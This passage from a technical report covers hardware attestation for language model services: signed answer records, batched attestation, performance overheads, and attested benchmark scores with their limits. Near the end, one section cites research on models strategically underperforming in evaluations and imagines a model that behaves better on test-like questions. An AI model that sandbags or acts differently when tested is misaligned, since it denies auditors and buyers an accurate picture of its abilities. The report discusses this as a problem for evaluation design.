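3. The hash in the answer record matches one that the buyer computes from the request it sent, the answer it received and the other recorded items.
4. The signatures are valid and the nonce is the one the buyer chose.

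The buyer needs to make the first check only once per signing key. Its software can repeat the others for every answer and reject any answer that fails. These checks detect substitutions that the outside tests missed. An 8-bit copy or a previous release of the model has a different hash from the 16-bit original, however similar their answers are. A provider that substitutes a model for one request in a thousand could not produce a valid record for that request. Many services send an answer token by token, though, so the buyer may have read the whole answer before the signature arrives.

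### One hardware report for many answers

Some verifiers may want a report signed by the hardware rather than by a key inside the TEE. Producing one for every answer is comparatively slow, so Duddu and He also let a single report cover a batch of answers, using a Merkle tree.

Suppose the batch contains answers for customers A, B, C and D. The program hashes each customer's request and answer into a value called a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and hashes the results together to get the root:

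root = hash(hash(L_A, L_B), hash(L_C, L_D))

The hardware's report covers only the root. Customer C receives its own leaf L_C, the neighbouring leaf L_D and the value hash(L_A, L_B). C can recompute the root from these and compare it with the one in the report. If any request or answer in the batch had changed, the root would be different. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with batch size, so a customer in a batch of 1,024 needs only ten, or 320 bytes.

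Customer C could learn what D asked by hashing likely questions and comparing the results with L_D, unless the program mixes a random value, called a salt, into each leaf. A drawback of batching is that C receives no proof until the batch is complete.

In one of Duddu and He's tests, with two to six parties, hardware attestation took 9.2 to 10.9 milliseconds per party in the smallest batches and 6.1 to 6.6 in the largest. Signing with the key inside the TEE took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a provider to sign every answer separately and use batches only for verifiers that require a hardware signature.

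### Cohere's attestation flow

Cohere, which develops and sells language models, has deployed part of this chain. Its *Remote Attestation* describes the procedure for a service called Model Vault Encrypted. The customer runs a small program, which Cohere calls a proxy, on its own side of the connection. The proxy uses Oblivious HTTP, which encrypts web requests so that intermediaries can forward them without reading them.

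The proxy sets up an attested channel to a confidential virtual machine. Once the machine's evidence passes verification, the proxy encrypts the customer's request with the public key in that evidence and sends it through Cohere's load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers. Only an attested virtual machine can decrypt the request, and it encrypts the answer before sending it back.

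What the customer can check personally depends on the processor.

| Link in the chain | AMD processor | Intel processor |
|---|---|---|
| The processor is genuine and runs the expected software | The customer's proxy checks the evidence | Intel's online service checks it, and the proxy checks Intel's signature |
| The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode | NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU, and the proxy checks NVIDIA's signature | Intel's online service checks it |
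| The encryption key belongs to the attested machine | The proxy checks | The proxy checks |
| The expected measurements match the source code | The customer can rebuild the published code and compare | The customer can rebuild the published code and compare |

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce whenever it fetches the key. On Intel machines, it accepts a signed token from Intel that stays valid for a few minutes. A customer who doubts Intel's service can ask for evidence that the service ran unmodified code inside Intel's older SGX enclaves. However, that evidence also depends on Intel's hardware.

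Cohere publishes the expected measurements as signed releases. For AMD machines, the proxy installs a release only if its signature ties it to Cohere's release process and to Rekor, a public transparency log. The log is append-only, and anyone can detect if an entry is later deleted or altered. If Cohere released special measurements for one customer, that would leave a public trace.

Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload and the rules for running containers, but not the model's weights. The measured workload may check a hash of the weights, and a customer could find out by reading the code, which Cohere says is open. Without such a check, the customer would know which program had answered but not which model.

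Cohere also sends an attestation certificate with each response, covering the processor, GPU, software and policy, but Cohere does not describe a signature over the answer. The encrypted connection can assure the customer that the answer came from the attested machine, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute, because the customer also holds the key that encrypts the answer and could have invented the text. Duddu and He's answer record would be stronger evidence, because only the program inside the TEE can sign it.

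### Load balancers that decrypt requests

Many web services decrypt traffic at the load balancer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a version of confidential inference in which the service provider does this and then forwards the request to the TEE. This lets the provider read the customer's request. It also breaks the attested channel, because the customer's encrypted connection now ends at an unattested machine, which could send the request to a cheaper model.

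Signed answers can restore the proof of identity, but not privacy. The load balancer can read the request but can't access the signing key inside the TEE, so if it sends the request elsewhere, it can't supply a valid signature. If it truncates the conversation or inserts an instruction, the request hash in the signed record won't match the hash of the request the buyer sent.

An honest service may also need to change the request before passing it to the model, for example by converting a PDF into text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes recording hashes of both the original document and the converted text. Its example is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. An auditor with the original document can repeat the conversion and check whether the agency left anything out. The provider of a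 hosted model could use the same two hashes if it published its conversion program.

### Secret models and hidden prompts

When a developer keeps its weights secret, a buyer can learn very little from their hash at first. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed hash. Whenever the program inside the TEE serves a model under that name, it checks that the weights it loads have that hash. A buyer who tested the model in March could then confirm that the same weights were in use in June. This partly solves a problem for outside testers of closed models, whose reference changes whenever the official service does.

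The alias can't show that the name was accurate in the first place. A developer could give a small model an impressive name and serve that same model from the start. The hash becomes informative when someone the buyer trusts connects it to another fact. For example, an evaluator could publish a benchmark score together with the hash of the tested model, as a system called Attestable Audits does.

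An auditor could also inspect the secret components under a confidentiality agreement. In Bicakci's scheme, an agency that scores proposals keeps its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Each evaluation produces a signed, timestamped record with the hashes of the input, the measurements of the model and scoring rules, and the result. An outside auditor compares the measurements with approved values. Applicants learn that the approved model and rules produced their score, but don't see either. Bicakci notes that this doesn't prove the score is fair or scientifically correct.

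Nobody can reconstruct 140 gigabytes of weights from a 32-byte hash, but someone might guess the exact wording of a short hidden system prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it. The provider should therefore hash the prompt with a salt and give the salt only to the auditor. The buyer can then see when the prompt changes, and the auditor can read it.

Some system prompts include details that change, such as the date or the customer's name, and a hash of the complete prompt would change with them. Bicakci's record refers instead to a prompt template, the fixed text with gaps for these details. The measured program would have to restrict what can go into the gaps, or the provider could use one to insert new instructions.

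### Models that change every week

A developer that updates its model every week produces 52 valid hashes a year. If the buyer's software accepts only one hash, the service stops working at the next update. But accepting any hash the developer signs would let the developer approve a cheaper model at any time.

A transparency log is a workable compromise. Before serving a new version of a model, the developer would log its name, hash and release date, and the buyer's software would accept only logged hashes. Cohere's use of Rekor for its software measurements shows that a provider can automate such a check, and the same method would work for weights.

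A new log entry shows the buyer when to repeat its own tests, though not whether the new version is any good. The log also makes it hard for the developer to serve a weaker model to selected customers, because that model's hash would have to appear in public. The buyer should check that the hash it receives belongs to the current entry, because old releases remain in the log and a provider could otherwise keep serving one under the new name.

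### Secret and faulty serving code

Providers compete partly on speed, so they may want to keep their serving code private. Private code is harder to accommodate than private weights. Even if a small public program correctly hashed the weights and passed them to the private code, that code could ignore them and use others, or contain a small model of its own. Cai and colleagues therefore require the serving program to be open source but allow the weights to stay private.

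Pattern Labs and Anthropic reach a similar position in writing about privacy. They advise keeping all secrets out of the program, since others may reverse-engineer it, and making its source code available to every party. They also describe sharing the source code between only the model owner and the service provider. A buyer of model access would then have to trust one of those two companies.

If the provider refuses to publish its code, an independent auditor could read it, build it and publish the resulting hash as a reference value. The auditor has to confirm that the finished program was built from that source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer that anyone be able to reproduce the builds of the program, its container and the final machine image. If the builds aren't reproducible, the auditor can compare the program with its source using binary-analysis tools, or the parties can adopt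 a program that a third party has already built and checked. If the provider uses published standard code instead, the buyer doesn't have to trust an auditor, but the provider gives up any private speed improvements.

Even open code can contain mistakes. In September 2025, Anthropic reported three bugs in its own serving systems that a weights hash would not have revealed. One sent some requests to servers configured for longer inputs, and the other two disrupted how servers chose tokens.

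A record that included the server's configuration could have exposed the first bug. Faults in choosing tokens are harder to detect, because attestation still succeeds if the approved program contains the bug. The same applies to errors introduced by a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, because an auditor who repeats the build will reproduce them. Using standard serving code doesn't remove the problem either. One engineer's fresh vLLM installation mishandled Kimi's tool calls.

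Signed records would still help after someone discovered the fault. They would show which version of the code produced each answer, so the provider could identify the affected customers, and customers could check the provider's list. Buyers still need to test the answers to discover the fault.

### What the evidence costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time attestation adds to answers on an H100. It raised the time for one response from Llama 3.1 8B from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and the time for a session of 50 prompts from 227 to 256 seconds. Both increases were about 29 seconds because the framework hashed the 15-gigabyte model once per proof, and hashing took most of the extra time. Producing the processor and GPU reports took less than a second.

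| Model | One response: without and with evidence | Session: without and with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s and 43.3 s | 227.0 s and 256.2 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.1 s and 40.6 s | 471.2 s and 489.7 s |
| Phi-4 Mini | 13.4 s and 29.9 s | 232.7 s and 249.4 s |

Hashing the weights at start-up spares customers nearly all of this delay. Duddu and He's program took 58 to 65 seconds to hash models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reused the hash for every answer. At the faster rate Chantasantitam and colleagues achieved, hashing 140 gigabytes would take a little over four minutes, unless the provider hashed several parts at once.

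Loading the weights onto a protected GPU is also slower. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, 140 gigabytes would take 40 seconds instead of less than three. Another of their tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second with protection. These delays hardly affect a server that runs for weeks, but they matter to a provider that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

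Attestation software need not slow a server down once it is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation layer added no measurable overhead when Llama 3.1 8B ran on an H200 already in confidential mode.

### What protected inference costs

The larger running overhead comes from encryption between the processor and the GPU. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on the same H100 with and without a TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15.4%. The delay before the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request and from 68 to 79 with 64.

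Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a higher overhead on a rented Google Cloud machine. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral 7B and 17.5% for Qwen3 30B, a larger model. They report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected machine's throughput. Those figures show how much extra GPU capacity a provider needs to produce the same number of tokens. Duddu and He cite this benchmark, among others, to support their statement that TEEs add less than 7% overhead, but its results contradict that statement.

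Protection also lowered the load at which the machine reached its maximum throughput. With protection, Qwen3 30B's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, at 0.84 requests per second, while without protection it rose until 40 requests and reached 1.01 per second. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point, but did not investigate what caused the slowdown.

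Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did look for causes on the newer B200. They ran each workload on the same machine with protection on and off. The table shows some of their results beside the H100 figures.

| Hardware and load | Model | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100, 64 requests (Cai and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
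| 1 H100, 10 new requests per second (Wang and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 1,459 | 1,239 | 15.0% |
| 1 H100, 5 new requests per second (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3 30B | 994 | 820 | 17.5% |
| 1 B200, 64 requests, unmodified software (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen3 8B | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| 1 B200, 64 requests (Asad and Grunseid) | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| 8 B200s, 128 requests (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax M2.7 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% |

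The loss of 38.9% came from the way the serving program SGLang schedules its work. Normally, the processor copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, the unmodified program waits for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copying to a separate worker restored the overlap, and a quantized 72-billion-parameter model then lost less than 1% of its throughput with up to 32 simultaneous requests. When Asad and Grunseid varied the length of inputs and answers, the typical loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

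Each command the processor sends to the GPU also takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test with vLLM, generating one token for each of eight requests took about 185 commands, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Larger batches make each step longer, so the same delay is a smaller share of it. A provider can reduce the number of commands by recording a sequence of them and submitting it at once. In a simplified test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

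Running a model on several GPUs adds overhead because the traffic between them has to be encrypted. In repeated runs with 32 simultaneous requests, MiniMax M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its throughput on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. The four-GPU setup delivered 94% as many tokens as the eight-GPU one, so a provider that spreads a model over more GPUs than it needs adds encryption overhead and gains little speed.

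Encryption reduces performance most when answers are short, because processing the input then makes up a larger share of the work. The model must process the whole input before it starts writing, and this step sends a lot of encrypted traffic between the GPUs. With 1,024-token inputs on eight B200s, the performance loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers, although single runs varied by roughly two percentage points.

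## Proving an accuracy score

A signed answer record shows which model wrote an answer, but not how often that model is right. To judge accuracy, buyers usually rely on benchmark scores that the developer measured and published. A buyer can repeat the test if the weights are public, but otherwise can only send questions to the service, without knowing whether it runs the version the developer tested.

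In an attested evaluation, a program inside a TEE loads the model and the test, computes the score and signs a report that binds them together:

report = Sign(hash(model), hash(tokenizer), hash(test set), hash(scoring code), score)

Each hash prevents a different kind of cheating. Without them, a provider could test a large model and sell a small one, drop the hardest questions, or edit the scoring code to accept wrong answers. The hash of the scoring code can come from the hardware's measurement of the program. The report also needs a nonce to show it is fresh. For a language model, the prompt format and decoding settings must appear in the report or in the measured code, because they also affect the score.

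### Small classifiers on Intel SGX

In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built attested evaluation for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a few categories. They wanted to make model cards verifiable. These short documents describe a model's training data, intended uses and test results, and readers have to trust the developer to fill them in honestly. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, can run some tests itself and sign the results, but the developer then has to hand over the model and can certify only the metrics that Hugging Face computes.

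In their system, a Python script called a measurer runs inside an SGX enclave. It hashes the model and the test set as it reads them into protected memory, then computes

accuracy = correct predictions / test records

and obtains a hardware signature over the two hashes and the result. The enclave's measurement covers the script and the software libraries it uses.

A verifier has to know what each measurer does. Duddu and colleagues' verifier keeps a list of approved measurers and the kind of claim each may make, so a script approved for measuring accuracy can't issue a fairness certificate. An outside organisation can also sign a statement that a test set suits a particular task. The hardware can't supply this judgement about the data because it isn't the result of a computation.

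Duddu and colleagues tested six classifiers with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters, on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.35% to the running time. For the larger film-review model, the evaluation took 109 minutes and generating the evidence took 0.14 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter language model is more than 500 times the size of the largest classifier. Asokan writes in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that SGX can't run such models efficiently. Later systems therefore moved to TEEs that protect whole virtual machines.

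### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a language model developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer won't share its weights. The auditor won't show the developer its questions, because the developer might train on them, and shares the test code and data only with a regulator. The protocol has three steps:

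1. Prepare. A TEE starts from a published software image, and the developer sends it the model over an attested channel. The TEE quantizes the model, returns the smaller version in encrypted form and publishes a report linking the hashes of the two versions. A developer can skip this step if the audit machine can hold the full model.
2. Audit. A new TEE attests a new key. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops the test code or the model from interfering with the rest of the program. It releases one overall score and publishes a report in a transparency log.
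3. Inference. Another TEE downloads the earlier reports, loads the developer's model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. Users can then send it encrypted prompts, and each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the model and its audit score.

The inference step makes the certificate useful by letting a buyer check that the model answering now is the one that earned the score. In the published pseudocode, the audit step signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the score separately, although the paper's text describes the report as covering the score. Anyone building the system should include the score in the signed data, because otherwise the operator could replace it.

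Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon TEE, without using a GPU. They tested a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test called XSum, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit copy on ordinary processors and the 16-bit model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

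| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

By these figures, a token from the enclave cost about 48 times as much as one from the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times, which compares the GPU with four processor cores outside an enclave (2.61 / 0.12). A token from the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as one from those cores, mainly because getting four cores inside the enclave required renting a larger machine. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a GPU.

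The 7.5-point gap in MMLU accuracy may overstate the damage from quantization. About a tenth of the enclave model's answers contained no readable choice of A, B, C or D. Counting these as wrong gives 51.4%, and leaving them out gives 57.4%. For the GPU model, the text gives both 54.6% and 58.9% without clearly explaining the difference. If the lower figure counts unreadable answers as wrong and the higher one leaves them out, the gap is 3.2 points by the first method and 1.5 points by the second.

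### Evaluation on a protected GPU

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran attested evaluations on an H100 attached to an Intel trust domain. In *PAL\*M*, they define the evaluation and its evidence as follows:

score = Eval(model, tokenizer, test set)

evidence = h(model), h(tokenizer), h_D(test set), h(score), GPU attestation

Here, h is an ordinary hash function. The evaluation code doesn't need its own entry because the processor measures the virtual machine that contains it. The hardware's report also includes the name of the operation and a challenge from whoever requested it.

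The function h_D depends on where the dataset is stored. If the whole dataset fits in protected memory, the program loads it and hashes it once. Many machine-learning programs instead leave the data on disk and read each record when they need it. They then have to hash each record as they read it, because the host controls the disk. An ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records, and training programs usually read them in random order, so two runs on the same data would produce different hashes.

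Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a multiset hash. The program turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2,048-bit prime q:

MSH(D) = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

The product is the same in whatever order the records are read. Each factor includes the record's position in the dataset, so presenting question 7 as question 8 changes the product. Omitting or repeating a question also changes it. A benchmark's publisher will probably release only an ordinary hash of the file, so a separate attested program can read the dataset once and sign both that hash and the product. This takes 3.65 milliseconds per record.

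The table gives the time to run MMLU, in minutes. The times for runs without evidence come from a machine already in confidential mode, so they include the time spent on encryption.

| Model | Test set in memory: without and with evidence | Test set on disk: without and with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.73 and 7.93 | 7.80 and 8.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.15 and 13.27 | 13.30 and 14.41 |
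| Phi-4 Mini | 8.35 and 8.47 | 8.43 and 9.39 |

For Llama, producing the evidence took 12 seconds with the test in memory, mostly to hash the model, and 59 seconds with the test on disk. Leaving the test on disk saved only 15 megabytes of memory, so a provider has little reason to do it for a benchmark of this size. The multiset hash is more useful for training data such as the Pile, which contains more than 800 gigabytes of text. On a translation test with 3,003 records and much longer answers, Llama took about two hours, and producing the evidence added half a minute.

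### From a valid report to the buyer's own results

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model publishes an attested score of 80%, and every signature and hash in the report is valid. A buyer would like to conclude that the model will answer about 80% of the buyer's own questions correctly. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. Genuine hardware: a real TEE produced the report, and nobody had broken its protection.
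2. Sound scoring: the code measures what the benchmark's name suggests.
3. Unleaked test: the model did not learn the questions or answers during training.
4. Full reporting: the developer did not run the test many times and publish the best result.
5. Same service: the buyer gets the tested model with the tested settings, and it behaves as it did in the test.
6. Similar work: the buyer's questions resemble those in the benchmark.

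Attestation directly supports the premise about hardware and most of the premise about the service. It identifies the scoring code for a buyer to inspect. It can also help prevent leaks and selective reporting if the evaluator designs the test to do so, but it gives no evidence of how well the model performs on the buyer's own work.

### Hardware and scoring code

To avoid relying on one hardware maker, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each buyer can choose which one to trust. However, this puts the secret weights and questions in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the secrets.

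A correctly signed score can also come from a misleading calculation. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". The 4-bit Llama model's two scores, 51.4% and 57.4%, came from the same answers, scored under different rules for unreadable ones. Schnabl and colleagues' program also skipped any prompt too long for the model's configured input limit, which could inflate a model's score on a test with many long documents. The prompt also affects the score. Their 16-bit model scored 58.9% without worked examples in the prompt, while the published score for Llama with five examples is 66.7%.

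A TEE could sign any of these figures as an MMLU score. A buyer comparing two sellers should therefore check that both certificates contain the same benchmark name and the same hash for the scoring code.

Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes an open-source framework, begun at TikTok in 2024, in which the developer and its customer first agree on an evaluation script. The developer then loads the model into a TEE, which runs the script, and the signed result contains a nonce and hashes of the model and the script. The result has no separate hash of the test questions, so the script has to contain them or check their hash itself.

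### Questions the model has already seen

If a model has trained on the benchmark, its score partly measures memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another that found leaks inflate scores more when the model is larger or has seen more of the test. The hash in an attested report identifies the test set, but it can't show that the training data excluded it.

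A developer could also attest the training. The systems built by Duddu and colleagues and by Chantasantitam and colleagues can each produce a signed report that links a model's hash to the hash of its training data. An auditor with access to the data could then search it for test questions, although a simple search would miss reworded copies. The method is also far from commercial scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, which has 124 million parameters, and left training across many machines to future work.

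A developer can show more simply that a model wasn't trained on the test questions by logging a hash of the finished weights before the evaluator writes the questions. But the evaluator has to write new questions for each release or keep the old ones secret.

Keeping test questions secret is difficult when the model is secret too. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, noted that an evaluator who sends questions to the developer's service reveals them, while a developer who sends the weights to the evaluator gives away its main asset. A TEE can receive both the questions and the weights without showing either side the other's secret. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried this with GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, so neither risked revealing anything confidential. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the software used in the trial, describes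 it as useful preparation in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test that used real confidential weights and prompts. Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. The evaluation with AVERI ran on a protected H100 in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

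Secret code complicates such a test because a developer's program could copy the questions out of the TEE. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if a tool inside the TEE confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, Gemini relied on too many proprietary functions for the method to cover all of its code, but AVERI agreed to go ahead. Google was both the developer and the cloud operator, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Nobody outside the company could reproduce the builds of the operating system.

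AVERI also decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff score them. This kept the prompts secret from Google, but anyone else who relies on a score has to trust that AVERI marked the answers correctly. Because the questions are secret, the public also has to trust the evaluator to choose good ones. Trask and colleagues found that computing cost was a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review.

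### How much a score can vary by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The enclave scored 51.4% on 500 MMLU questions, so the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4.4 points, so the data are consistent with a true accuracy between 47.0% and 55.8%. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the margin, and 10,000 questions would reduce it to about one point.

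The model's random choice of tokens also makes its score vary between runs. The 4-bit Llama model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on three machines, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to this randomness. Encrypting memory doesn't make an enclave's arithmetic less accurate, so a buyer shouldn't treat the 1.2-point difference between the enclave and the ordinary four-core machine as meaningful.

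Developers can reduce this variation by repeating the test. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports averages over several trials on smaller benchmarks. An attested report should include the number of questions and trials so that a buyer can work out the margin of error. Otherwise, a seller with a certified score of 52% could claim to beat a rival with 50%, even though two equally accurate models can easily differ by that much on 500-question tests.

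### Publishing only the best run

A developer can exploit chance by running the test repeatedly and publishing the highest score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 51.4% and its developer makes 20 runs, each with a fresh random draw of 500 questions. The scores vary around 51.4% with a standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so

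average best score = 51.4 + 1.87 × 2.24 ≈ 55.6%

A developer who reported only the best of 20 runs would overstate the model's accuracy by about 4 points on average, without changing the model, the scoring code or any answer. The average overstatement would be 2.6 points with five runs and 5.6 with 100. The buyer also couldn't rely on the usual margin of error, because the chance of a score more than 4.4 points too high rises from 2.5% for a single run to 40% for the best of 20.

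Each of those runs could produce a valid attestation report. The nonce proves that a report is fresh, but not that it is the only one. Sun and Choi list cherry-picking among the problems that ManaTEE addresses, but their procedure doesn't count runs or log them publicly. The computing time wouldn't discourage a developer much. At the speeds Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, 20 attested runs of the whole MMLU benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B would take less than three hours on one H100.

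Developers can also choose among models. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best. Selling the best variant is reasonable, but its winning score probably includes some luck. Retesting it on questions that played no part in the selection removes the bias that the selection introduced.

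An evaluator could prevent most selective reporting by fixing the rules before the test:

1. The developer logs the hashes of the model and the scoring code, the decoding settings and the number of runs.
2. The evaluator then supplies a random number that determines which questions the program draws.
3. The program logs the start of each run before it reads any questions, and logs the score at the end.

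The developer can't choose a favourable set of questions, because it commits to everything else before the draw. An operator can still switch off the machine, but the log would then show a run that started but produced no score, which buyers could treat as a failure. Logging also makes repeated runs useful, because a buyer who can see all 20 scores can average them, which cuts the margin of error from 4.4 points to about one.

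A log can't record practice runs outside the TEE. If the questions are public, a developer can try many prompts and settings in private and make one official run with whichever worked best. If the questions are secret, the evaluator controls how often the developer can try. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor has to encrypt the test for a new key at each audit, so it knows how many audits took place and could publish the count.

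### The tested model in service

The identity evidence described earlier lets a buyer confirm that the weights in service have the hash in the certificate, but the accuracy score applies only if the settings match too. Unless Google notes otherwise, its scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are for default sampling settings and "high thinking", which lets the model reason at length before it answers. They don't apply to a customer who chooses less thinking to save money. The effect on accuracy can be large, and shortened reasoning may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on medical questions through resellers than through Google.

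An evaluation report should therefore list the same settings as the signed answer records, including the system prompt and the limit on reasoning. The buyer's software could compare the two and warn the buyer when a request falls outside the tested configuration.

Even identical weights and settings don't guarantee identical behaviour, because a model may respond differently to prompts that look like a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research in which language models strategically underperformed in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability from a safety auditor. A seller advertising accuracy would benefit from the reverse, such as a model trained to reason carefully about exam questions and less carefully about everything else. The hash would match both during testing and in ordinary use, because the same weights produce both behaviours.

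Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop a model from behaving differently during a test, since it still reads the questions and may recognise their style. Evaluators could reword some questions to look like ordinary requests and send them through the normal serving program. If the model did much worse on the reworded versions, its certified score would be a poor predictor of its accuracy in everyday use. The signed records would rule out a change of weights as the cause of the difference.

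### Scores for quantized copies

A developer may certify the full-precision model and then sell a cheaper quantized version. The certificate doesn't cover the quantized weights directly, but an attested conversion can link the two versions. Chantasantitam and colleagues' program records the hashes of the original model, the tokenizer, the configuration and the quantized model, along with the type of conversion. When they quantized Llama 3.1 8B, producing this evidence increased the total time from 774 to 813 seconds.

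That record proves that the smaller model came from the certified one by a stated method, but not how much accuracy was lost in the conversion. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues found that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.2% of MMLU questions correctly and an 8-bit copy 57.5%, counting only readable answers. A 2-bit copy lost more accuracy, mainly because it gave more unreadable answers. The loss at 8 bits can be larger on other tasks, as Cai and colleagues found when they tested Llama 3 8B on mathematics.

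*Attestable Audits* also uses the link in the opposite direction. Its prepare step lets a developer audit the quantized model, because the full one may not fit in the TEE, and then deploy the full model. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit a "valid approximation" for the full model. This is plausible for general accuracy, since a full-precision model usually does at least as well as its quantized copy. The argument is weaker for safety, because a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. A dishonest developer might also be able to train a model that behaves differently once quantized.

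Where possible, the evaluator should test the version that customers will use. Chantasantitam and colleagues took eight minutes to run MMLU with attestation on Llama at full precision, less than the 13.5 minutes they needed to quantize the model and produce evidence that they had done so. A small loss of accuracy is hard to measure. With separate random samples, each version would need to answer about 11,000 questions before a difference of 1.3 points exceeded the 95% margin. Giving both versions the same questions reduces that number, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison.

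### The buyer's own questions

A benchmark score is an average over a particular mixture of questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 40% of hard ones. On a benchmark in which 80% of the questions are easy, it scores 80%. A buyer whose questions are only 30% easy would see 55%:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

Nobody has misreported anything, and every hash in the certificate is correct. If the certificate gave a separate score for each type of question, the buyer could reweight the scores to match its own work, though each score would have a wider margin of error because it covers fewer questions. Releasing many detailed scores could also reveal something about a secret test, which is one reason for an audit program to output only the total.

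A buyer with unusual work would learn more from its own test. It could collect past requests, prepare correct answers and send both to a TEE that holds the seller's model, much as AVERI did with its prompts. The seller couldn't read the questions or tune the model to them, and the buyer would receive a score for the exact weights on offer. With 500 questions, that score would have a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points.

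## Latency, uptime and other service-level terms

A customer may get accurate answers from the right model and still find the service slow or unavailable. Providers usually cover these risks in a service-level agreement (SLA), which sets targets and gives the customer a credit if the provider misses them. Attestation can help check some of these terms, but others depend on machines and networks outside the TEE.

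### Uptime promises

The table compares service-level terms from Google Cloud, Microsoft (2025) and AWS. The Google terms are in the *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, which Google last modified in June 2026. The AWS terms are in the *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for hosted models.

| | Uptime target | What counts against it | Credit, as a share of the monthly bill |
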